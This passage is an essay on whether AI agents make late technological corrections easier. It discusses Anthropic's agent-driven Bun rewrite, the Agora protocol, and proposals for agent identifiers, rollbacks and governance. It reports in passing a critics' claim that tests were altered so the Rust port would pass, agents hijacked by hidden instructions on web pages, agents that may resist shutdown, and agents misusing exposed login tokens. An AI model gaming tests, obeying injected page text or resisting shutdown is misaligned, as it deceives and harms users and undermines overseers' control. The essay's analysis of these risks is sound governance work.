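The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely compares this to a year's base salary for one engineer at a mid-tier company and notes that Anthropic's own cost was lower. On that comparison, the port cost about a third of what three engineers would earn in a year and took a thirty-third of the time. The time saved mattered more, because the prospect of a year without other improvements had ruled out the change.

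### Defects and delays after the port

Sumner merged the Rust code into the main version of Bun on 14 May, but the first stable release containing it came 14 weeks later, on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced that release along with many new features, so the port was probably not the only cause of the wait. Anthropic had been using the Rust version in Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his copy of Claude Code contained the names of 563 Rust files.

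By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and reported that his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, assertions check that something is true while a program runs. Bun's Zig assertions ran in every build, but the agents chose a kind of Rust assertion that is left out of the released version. One assertion contained the code that added a file to the list that Bun reloads when a developer edits a web page, so the released version stopped adding the file, although the testing version still did. In another case, an agent left in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored long filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the new limit.

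Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust tests to catch the faults in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old ones. He is not neutral either, since he created Zig, and Bun had been one of its best-known users and a donor. The 19 faults support his objection. But Sumner also relied on Rust's compiler, which catches many of the memory errors that the tests had missed. About 4% of the Rust code, however, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's usual memory guarantees do not fully apply.

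There is also some dispute about the tests, though both sides' claims could be true. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics said that some had been altered so that the Rust version would pass.

Some evidence of improvement comes from outside Anthropic. Prisma, which runs a hosting service on Bun, repeated a test that made the old Zig version leak memory. That version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 repetitions. Later release notes are less useful for judging the port. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 fixed issues in October, but such a total can include faults already in the Zig version.

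Gergely thinks other projects could repeat the method if they had a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and money to spend without being sure of the result. Probably few projects have such a test suite. The port is good evidence that agents can sharply reduce the cost of a late change in a well-tested program, but weak evidence that they can do so in ordinary software.

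### Agents that write their own protocol

Agents can also make it easier to agree on a format. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduced Agora, which lets agents start in ordinary language and develop a fixed format if they communicate often. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) calls Agora a meta-protocol, a protocol for agreeing on other protocols.

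In Marro and colleagues' main example, one agent manages bookings for guided tours of London and another provides weather forecasts. The two agents run on models from different companies.

1. The tour agent asks in a sentence for the London forecast for 27 September 2024.
2. The weather agent's model turns the question into a database search and replies in a sentence that it will be rainy and 11 degrees, with 12 millimetres of rain.
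3. After several such exchanges, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable format. It finds none and proposes one.
4. They agree that a request will contain a date and a location. The reply will contain the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres, and one of the words "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" and "snowy".
5. They record this in a protocol document, and each agent writes code to handle its side.
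6. Later requests carry the document's hash, a short code calculated from its text that identifies it. The programs now exchange forecasts without using a language model. If the code fails, the agents can return to ordinary language.

Negotiating the format and writing the code cost $0.043 in model use, while each exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average. The format therefore pays for itself by the third exchange. A hundred exchanges would cost $2.00 in ordinary language.

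Marro and colleagues also tested 85 assistants and 15 services, such as taxi firms and restaurants, on 1,000 requests. Agents could share their protocol documents, so many did not have to negotiate. The total cost was $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language. More than half of the Agora total still went on ordinary language, while checking whether an existing document was suitable accounted for 22%, writing code for 17% and negotiation for 6%.

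Agora's savings might be small compared with an established standard, because a format written by people would also have avoided most of the model use. Agora's advantage is that nobody has to foresee what agents will need to discuss. The test was simpler than real commerce, because every request needed only one round of communication and some tools, such as the one for ordering taxis, were imitations.

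Agora's most useful feature for control is how it handles changes. If the tour company later needs wind speeds, the two agents can write a new document with its own hash, without a committee's approval. Other agents keep using the old document, so their software doesn't break. This is close to what Collingridge meant by corrigibility.

A change that everyone must adopt would be harder to make. The 85 assistants and 15 services could form 1,275 pairs, and in the test, groups of agents sometimes developed similar formats independently. If a regulator wanted every purchase to record who had approved it, someone would have to find every format in use and make sure the agents changed it.

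### Connecting platforms that want to stay closed

Agora works only if both sides take part. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) argues that agents can also connect platforms whose owners would rather keep them separate. A large platform benefits if people lose their contacts and data when they leave. Its owner can refuse to offer an interface for other companies' programs, but still needs a website that people can use. An agent can read the pages and click the buttons as a person would.

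The best score on WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, rose from about 9% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. When two services offer interfaces for programs, an agent can match their data fields and write the code to connect them. Marro and Torr conclude that connections between services will become cheap and practically unavoidable. If they are right, owners will no longer be able to keep people on a harmful or outdated platform just by refusing to connect it to others.

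Marro and Torr also describe serious security problems. A malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords. A translation can omit an important field and corrupt data without anyone noticing, and a small change to a website can break the connection. They propose signed documents that list what each agent may do, software that checks every action against them, and a way to stop or reverse actions that break the rules. The checks would have to be fast and raise few false alarms, which they consider the hardest part.

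Language models should be better than fixed software at translating meaning, but they cannot supply permission that nobody gave. Suppose an old payment format has no field for a spending limit and the new one requires one. An agent could read the customer's earlier messages and guess that the customer would accept a limit of $200. That guess may be sensible, but the customer hasn't agreed to it, so a bank should not treat it as a signed limit.

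The legal objection is that many platforms' terms of service prohibit automated access. Marro and Torr describe the law here as a grey area and its enforcement as inconsistent. Companies also have technical defences, such as Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected AI crawlers through pages of nonsense to waste their resources.

Platform owners have a reasonable complaint too, because they pay for the servers and lose advertising income when agents visit instead of people. Marro and Torr accept this and want agents to pay the same fees and follow the same limits as human developers. But this weakens their claim that connections are unavoidable, since an owner can set the fee high enough to keep rivals out.

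A law requiring services to connect with each other would be more dependable than accessing a service against its owner's wishes. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones. Marro and Torr reply that such laws are slow and narrow, and that agents can help people move their data in the meantime.

### Cheap switching in the toy model

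The toy model from the discussion of IPv6 can show how much agents would help by lowering the cost of rewriting software. It has 100 partners, each worth 1 on the old standard and 1.3 on the new one, and switching costs 10. Suppose agents cut that cost to 1.

Without translation, switching is worthwhile when 1.3*n* − 1 > 100 − *n*, where *n* is the number of partners who have already switched. The threshold falls only from 48 partners to 44. With translation, switching is worthwhile when 0.3*n* > 1, so the threshold falls from 34 partners to 4.

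| Cost of switching | Threshold without translation | Threshold with translation | First organisation's loss without translation | First organisation's loss with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 34 | 110 | 10 |
| 1 | 44 | 4 | 101 | 1 |
| 0 | 44 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

Without translation, even free rewriting leaves the threshold at 44, because most of the first organisation's loss comes from giving up its partners. The main obstacle in this example was therefore coordination. Agents can also help with coordination if they make it cheap for an organisation to run both standards side by side, which has the same effect in the model as translation.

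The results assume perfect translation. Suppose instead that each exchange between the two standards loses a tenth of its value through errors and delays, and so is worth 0.9. With a switching cost of 1, switching is worthwhile when 0.5*n* > 11, which requires *n* to be at least 23 instead of 4. An unreliable translator therefore cancels much of the benefit of a low switching cost.

Organisations would still need a fine or a platform's entry rule to make them adopt safety features that mainly protect other people. With perfect translation, the penalty would have to cost an organisation just over 1, instead of just over 10, to change its decision. Agents could make such rules easier to impose, because companies would have less reason to resist them.

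### One owner's program and everybody's protocol

The Bun port changed the program behind an existing interface. Users kept the same commands, and most of their JavaScript ran as before, so they did not have to agree to anything or rewrite their own software. A breaking change to a protocol, however, alters the interface itself, so every organisation that uses the protocol has to respond.

Agents could still do much of that work. An agent might be able to update a small MCP server to the July 2026 version in an afternoon, but the server's owner has to want the change, check the result and publish it. The source code for some servers in MCP's registry is no longer available. An agent could write a replacement for one of these, but it could not make the old server's users switch.

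A network also has no equivalent of Bun's test suite. Sumner could decide what counted as correct behaviour and run every test before merging the code. Organisations that share a protocol can each test their own software, but a fault may appear only when two organisations' software interacts. Somebody would have to build and pay for tests across the whole network, and the organisations would have to agree on what counts as a pass.

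### Depending on agents for repairs

Agents that translate between protocols can become a new source of entrenchment. Marro and Torr warn that dependence may shift from platforms to the companies that supply the agents, and that these companies could then favour services that pay them. If thousands of firms connected through one company's model, a change to that model could disrupt all of them at once. Agora reduces this danger for routine exchanges because the agents write code that runs without a model and that people can inspect.

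Marro and Torr urge researchers to establish security rules and shared conventions now, while few people depend on agents. This is Collingridge's advice to act early, and it is in tension with the hope that agents will make late changes easier. Agents may make other technology easier to replace, but the agents themselves may become harder to replace as more people depend on them.

Bun already shows some signs of this. Piirainen, a Bun user, reports in his critique *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that one automated account made about 15,800 changes to the project in a month, while Sumner made 790. More than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision. He also quotes Sumner as saying that most proposals now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can follow the Rust code, because the agents translated it so closely. That advantage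 will shrink as agents keep changing the code faster than people can read it.

Agents that check each other's repairs may also miss the same errors. The agents that reviewed the Rust code ran on the same model as those that wrote it. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but the full 10% if they missed the same ones. Using models from different companies might help, but they could still have learned similar mistakes from similar training data.

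The agents may also be unavailable when people need them. Gergely reports that US export controls took Fable, the model used for the Bun port, out of service for a time. If agents caused a serious incident, a government or developer might withdraw the model that companies were relying on to repair the damage.

This possibility affects when to act. In the worked decision, the maintainers acted early when a late change would cost 20 and waited when it would cost 3. Suppose that agents reduce the cost to 3 if they are available and reliable, but that it stays at 20 otherwise. With a 10% chance of needing the fix, a harm of 2 and no doubt about the remedy, acting early is better when the expected cost of a late change is above 8. If *x* is the chance that the agents fail, the expected cost is 3 + 17*x*, so the maintainers should still act early if *x* is more than about 29%.

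The calculation also keeps the harm at 2 in both cases, although easy repairs do not help people the technology has already hurt. Even if agents could have redesigned every refinery in a week, they would not have reversed the effects of lead on children.

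## Proposals for identifying, tracing and stopping agents

Agents may be unavailable or unreliable when people need them for repairs, so some researchers want to set up other ways to correct problems in advance. To stop a faulty agent, people need to know which agent it is, who answers for it and how to undo what it did. Systems that provide this information would make late corrections easier, even if nobody knew when building them what would need correcting.

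### Agent infrastructure

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose what they call agent infrastructure: shared systems outside the agents themselves that affect how agents deal with the world. They compare it with traffic safety. Training improves individual drivers, but roads also have traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras. In the same way, a developer can train its own agents to behave well but has no say in how other developers train theirs. Agent infrastructure has three functions:

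- Attribution links actions and other information to an agent, or to the person or company behind it.
- Interaction tools shape how agents deal with websites, people and one another. For example, an oversight layer detects when an agent may need help or correction and lets somebody step in.
- Response tools help people find harmful actions and put them right. They include incident reports and rollbacks, which void or undo what an agent did.

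An agent identifier is a unique label for one running copy of an agent. Each copy has its own user, tools and history. Thousands of people may use the same model and software, so a marketplace should be able to block one faulty copy without blocking the rest. The identifier can also carry certificates, which are verifiable claims about the agent, such as how much it may do without approval.

Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can be held legally accountable. The link can stay confidential, much as anybody can read a car's number plate but the owner's details are kept in a register.

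Another tool, the agent channel, separates agents' traffic from other traffic. If malicious instructions were spreading from agent to agent, a website could close this channel and stay open to people. Chan and colleagues think it may be important to introduce such channels soon. Agents that struggle with pages designed for people have a reason to use a separate channel, but that reason disappears as they improve. The best agents already score close to people on the WebArena benchmark.

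### One faulty purchase

Suppose a small firm lets an agent spend up to $2,000 on office supplies and asks it to buy one chair. A seller has hidden an instruction in its product page, and the agent orders ten chairs at $190 each. A signed payment mandate would not prevent this, because the order is within the limit. With the tools that Chan and colleagues describe, the case might go like this:

1. Before accepting the order, the marketplace checks the agent's identifier and certificates. It learns that a real company is responsible for the agent, but not which one.
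2. The firm's oversight layer compares the order with the request. If it flagged the difference, an employee could cancel the order at once, but suppose it misses it.
3. The firm notices the charge the next day. It files an incident report with the agent's identifier, the order and the address of the product page.
4. Investigators look for other reports about the same page or agent. If the agent had created helper agents, its identifier could link their actions to it as well.
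5. The marketplace suspends the seller's page and that copy of the agent. Other copies keep working.
6. An auditor reads the agent's log and certifies that the page hijacked it. The marketplace cancels the order, and the bank returns the $1,900.

These steps require preparation, because investigators can read a log only if the agent kept one. But people can prepare without predicting the hidden instruction, and most of the same tools would help if the agent had simply misread the request. Collingridge saw this advantage in corrigibility, although Croy's objection about deciding how much to spend on it still applies.

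The tools also have limits, many of which Chan and colleagues describe. If the chairs have already arrived, somebody has to pay to return them. Merchants may resist rollbacks because they make sales less certain. Easy refunds could also make users and developers careless, since other people would pay for their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with premiums and deductibles to discourage this. Rollbacks cannot undo some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot.

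Incident reports become harder to use if agents can write convincing false ones. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive and 100 are genuine. A filter that keeps 90% of the genuine reports and rejects 95% of the false ones would pass 90 genuine reports and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the remaining reports would be genuine. Requiring reporters to prove their identity would help, but incident reporting would then depend on identity binding.

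Certificates can mislead people too. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing the checks it claimed. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

Attackers can also steal identifiers, much as OpenAI's agents used exposed login tokens, so an agent that breaks the rules may be using someone else's identifier.

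### Agents that nobody is watching

Identifiers could also help people deal with agents that keep running after their owners lose track of them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who has compared such agents to space junk. A satellite can stay in orbit long after its owner has stopped using it, and other spacecraft have to avoid it. Similarly, an agent may keep following instructions that no longer make sense, placing orders or sending messages after its owner has changed jobs or forgotten about it.

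Kolt explains why the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, offers only limited help. A human agent's authority can end when the agent should realise that the client would no longer want the work done. A buyer who learns that a client's shop has closed knows to stop ordering stock, but an AI agent may never notice the change. Fines and loss of reputation may not deter an AI agent, because it does not necessarily value money or standing. Shutting it down may be expensive if important work depends on it, and some agents may be able to resist.

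Helper agents make the problem worse. Under agency law, people acting for a client can normally appoint someone else only in an emergency or if they reasonably believe the client consents. But an AI agent may be able to create helpers whenever they seem useful, so stopping the original agent may leave its helpers running.

Putting an expiry date on agents' identifiers would limit the number of abandoned agents without anyone having to find them. If people lost track of 1,000 agents a day and each ran for another 200 days on average, about 200,000 abandoned agents would be running at any time. If identifiers expired every 30 days unless the owner renewed them, an abandoned agent's identifier would remain valid for about 15 days on average, so only about 15,000 abandoned agents would have valid identifiers at any time. This would only work if websites and other services refused agents with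 expired identifiers. Some owners would also forget to renew agents they still wanted.

Even an owner that is looking for its agents can miss one, as OpenAI did when it shut down the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Identifying an agent's owner does not settle who should pay for the harm it does. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the worked decision, this would shift more of the costs to people able to make the fix, giving them more reason to act early.

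Agency law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents. If courts applied it, victims would bear the cost of harms that nobody had predicted, the kind that most concerned Collingridge.

### User-controlled agents and separate agent economies

An agent can be easy to trace and stop but still work against its user. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that most people will use agents controlled by the companies that dominate search, shopping and messaging, or by rivals trying to replace them. Such a "platform agent" could steer a shopper towards its owner's products. It would also learn the user's habits over the years, making it increasingly hard to switch to a rival agent that would have to start without that knowledge.

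Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates", which would act only for their users and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. These agents would need capable models that anyone can download, because a company that supplies a closed model can withdraw it or change its terms. They would also need affordable computing power. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to stop platforms from blocking these agents and to ensure that users can take their data with them when they switch.

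No platform would police the agent advocates, so Kapoor and colleagues also propose open protocols, clearinghouses and credentials for agents. A clearinghouse would handle transactions between agents, much as payment networks handle card purchases, and watch for fraud and collusion. Users could also tell their agents to deal only with others of similar ability, so that stronger agents could not exploit weaker ones.

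In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) focus more on how problems spread. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, part of one of the companies Kapoor and colleagues want to restrain. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have caused, and fear that agents buying and negotiating at high speed could cause similar crashes elsewhere.

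Tomašev and colleagues call an agent economy "permeable" if events inside it can easily affect the human economy, and vice versa. They expect a large, highly permeable one to develop by default. One way to make it less permeable would be to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money.

Suppose users hold $100 million worth of an agent currency, and a pricing fault makes their agents rush to sell it. If the rules allow only 2% to leave each day, at most $2 million reaches the outside economy on the first day, which gives people time to investigate. The limit would not protect users if the currency lost its value, and it would delay people who needed their money for other reasons. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless.

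Another proposal is to give every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time, so that nobody would prefer another user's share to their own. This could prevent some early inequality, but better agents may still bid more skilfully, and people without agents would be unable to take part in the auction.

Agent advocates would address whom agents serve before years of personal history tied users to a platform. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they would leave misuse, collusion and chain reactions largely unsolved. Researchers also do not yet know how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and companies that build agent advocates might come under pressure to turn them into platform agents.

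A separate economy could contain a chain reaction even if every agent in it were loyal. It would not settle who runs the economy or for whose benefit. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single party controls how permeable such an economy is, so keeping it separate would require cooperation. If one marketplace accepted only agent currency, for example, sellers could move to a rival that accepted dollars.

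The two proposals conflict in one respect. Agent advocates are useful partly because they can cross boundaries between services, but a separate economy depends on keeping a boundary. A compromise might let agents carry information freely but limit how fast they can move money.

### From one organisation to the open internet

How much a company can control depends on whose agents its own agents interact with. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers: one organisation, several organisations with agreed rules, and open environments.

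An organisation that runs every agent in a system, such as an internal system for processing claims, can change any part of it without asking anyone. When several organisations share a marketplace, their interests may conflict, and a member that discovers a fault might hide it to protect its reputation. On the open internet, failures can spread across a whole population of agents.

Applying these tiers to the main tools for identifying, tracing and stopping agents gives roughly this result:

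| Control | One organisation | Several organisations with agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review actions in advance | All agents | Its own agents, and others where the rules provide for it | Its own agents |
| Shut agents down | All agents | Its own agents, and others where the rules allow it | Its own agents |
| Identify agents | It issues every identifier | Members agree to recognise a common system | Only if both sides recognise the same system |
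| Investigate an incident | It can read every log | It needs other members to share logs | It has its own logs and any outside reports |
| Undo an action | It can restore its own records | The rules decide who must cooperate | It depends on banks, platforms or courts |

A company keeps control over its own agents at every step, and can still review their actions, restrict their tools and switch them off. But with each step it loses some control over other people's agents and over the effects its own agents have already had on others.

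Chan and colleagues consider rollbacks useful even if few organisations adopt them. This is true when an agent damages its owner's files, but in the chair example the firm needed the marketplace and the bank to cooperate. Identifiers are useful only if somebody else recognises them. A common standard would help, and NIST's consultations may contribute to one.

A company with authority over every agent may still fail to use it well. OpenAI could have stopped all the agents in its tests in June 2026, but its staff let them continue. In an open environment, companies face new kinds of failure in addition to these internal ones.

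Reid and colleagues consider two ways a company can run an agent in an open environment. It can restrict what the agent may do, for example by letting it read prices only from approved websites. The company then controls more of the risk but loses many of the benefits of using an agent. Or it can run a general-purpose agent under what they call polycentric governance, in which several bodies each govern part of the environment and none governs all of it.

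For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act, and they describe the gap if nobody can. They do not recommend policies, so governments still have to decide who should fill the gaps. They also warn that some oversight methods rely on features of current models that may not last. For example, a company that monitors agents by reading their written reasoning may lose that method when a new model's reasoning is harder to follow.

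### What early measures could entrench

Measures that make agents easier to control can become hard to remove. The most serious concern is surveillance, because a system that traces agents can also trace the people who use them. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use leaked records to identify agents worth targeting.

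Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold users' identities and release them only when necessary, such as for legal action. A credential could also show that a real person is responsible for an agent without naming that person. These protections are sensible, but the intermediary would still hold valuable records. A future government could demand wider access to them, and if they leaked, legislators could not undo the leak by repealing the identity rule.

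Kapoor and colleagues' proposal has a similar weakness. They want to free people from surveillance by platforms, but their clearinghouses would handle billions of small transactions. They argue that clearinghouses would not become new platforms because each would perform only one function. This would limit a clearinghouse's power, but one that everybody had to use would still be hard to replace.

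Early measures may also favor large companies. Chan and colleagues think identity binding could develop from existing login systems, such as Google accounts, which people use on many websites. A smaller company might build a better system and still fail because few services recognize it. A dominant company could also refuse to make its identifiers or reputation scores work on other services, just as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google.

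Finally, people may settle on the wrong rule. Chan and colleagues cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce where they can deliver internet traffic. The protocol does not verify these announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally made it unavailable worldwide. A version that verifies the announcements exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

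The worked decision can include this danger. Suppose that removing a wrong rule costs *E*, whether or not the harm it was meant to prevent ever appears. Acting early then pays when

*p* × *q* × (*h* + *C*) > 1 + (1 − *q*) × *E*.

In the earlier case with a 60% chance of choosing the right fix, the left side was 1.32, which justified acting early because *E* was zero. If *E* is 1, the right side rises to 1.4 and waiting is better. If *E* is only 0.5 because the rule has an expiry date or can run beside its replacement, the right side is 1.2 and acting early is better again.

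The objection is therefore strongest against measures that are hard to undo, such as a compulsory identity database, and much weaker against oversight layers and spending limits, which a company can adopt or drop on its own. Chan and colleagues recommend agreeing on ways to update shared systems. Agreement would be easiest before many organisations depend on those systems.

### The EU AI Act as an early rule

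The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before today's agents existed, and the Act became law in 2024. It places heavier duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The 2021 proposal could not have dealt specifically with agents that hire other agents or make purchases through a shared protocol.

Supporters can reply that the Act's general terms cover agents. Its definition of an AI system includes software with varying degrees of autonomy that can affect its surroundings. Kolt notes that the Act requires monitoring, record-keeping, disclosure and, in some contexts, human oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent identifiers could help companies meet the Act's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Detailed agent rules written in 2021 would probably have suited today's agents less well than these broad duties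 do.

Even if the Act covers agents, it may not control them effectively. The requirement to inform people does not clearly oblige an agent to identify itself to another agent. An agent that buys office chairs would probably not count as high-risk, so the strictest duties would not apply to it. Even where the Act requires human oversight, Kolt doubts that people alone can keep up with agents that work much faster than they do.

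An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, July 2026). The delay gives companies and standards bodies time to work out what oversight of an agent should involve. It also gives companies more time to build agents they may later have to redesign, which weakens Eguiluz and colleagues' argument that the Act sets rules before AI becomes embedded in institutions.

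The EU revised this early rule fairly quickly, eight months after the Commission proposed the postponement. But most companies had little to lose from a later deadline. A change that made their existing compliance work useless would probably meet more resistance.
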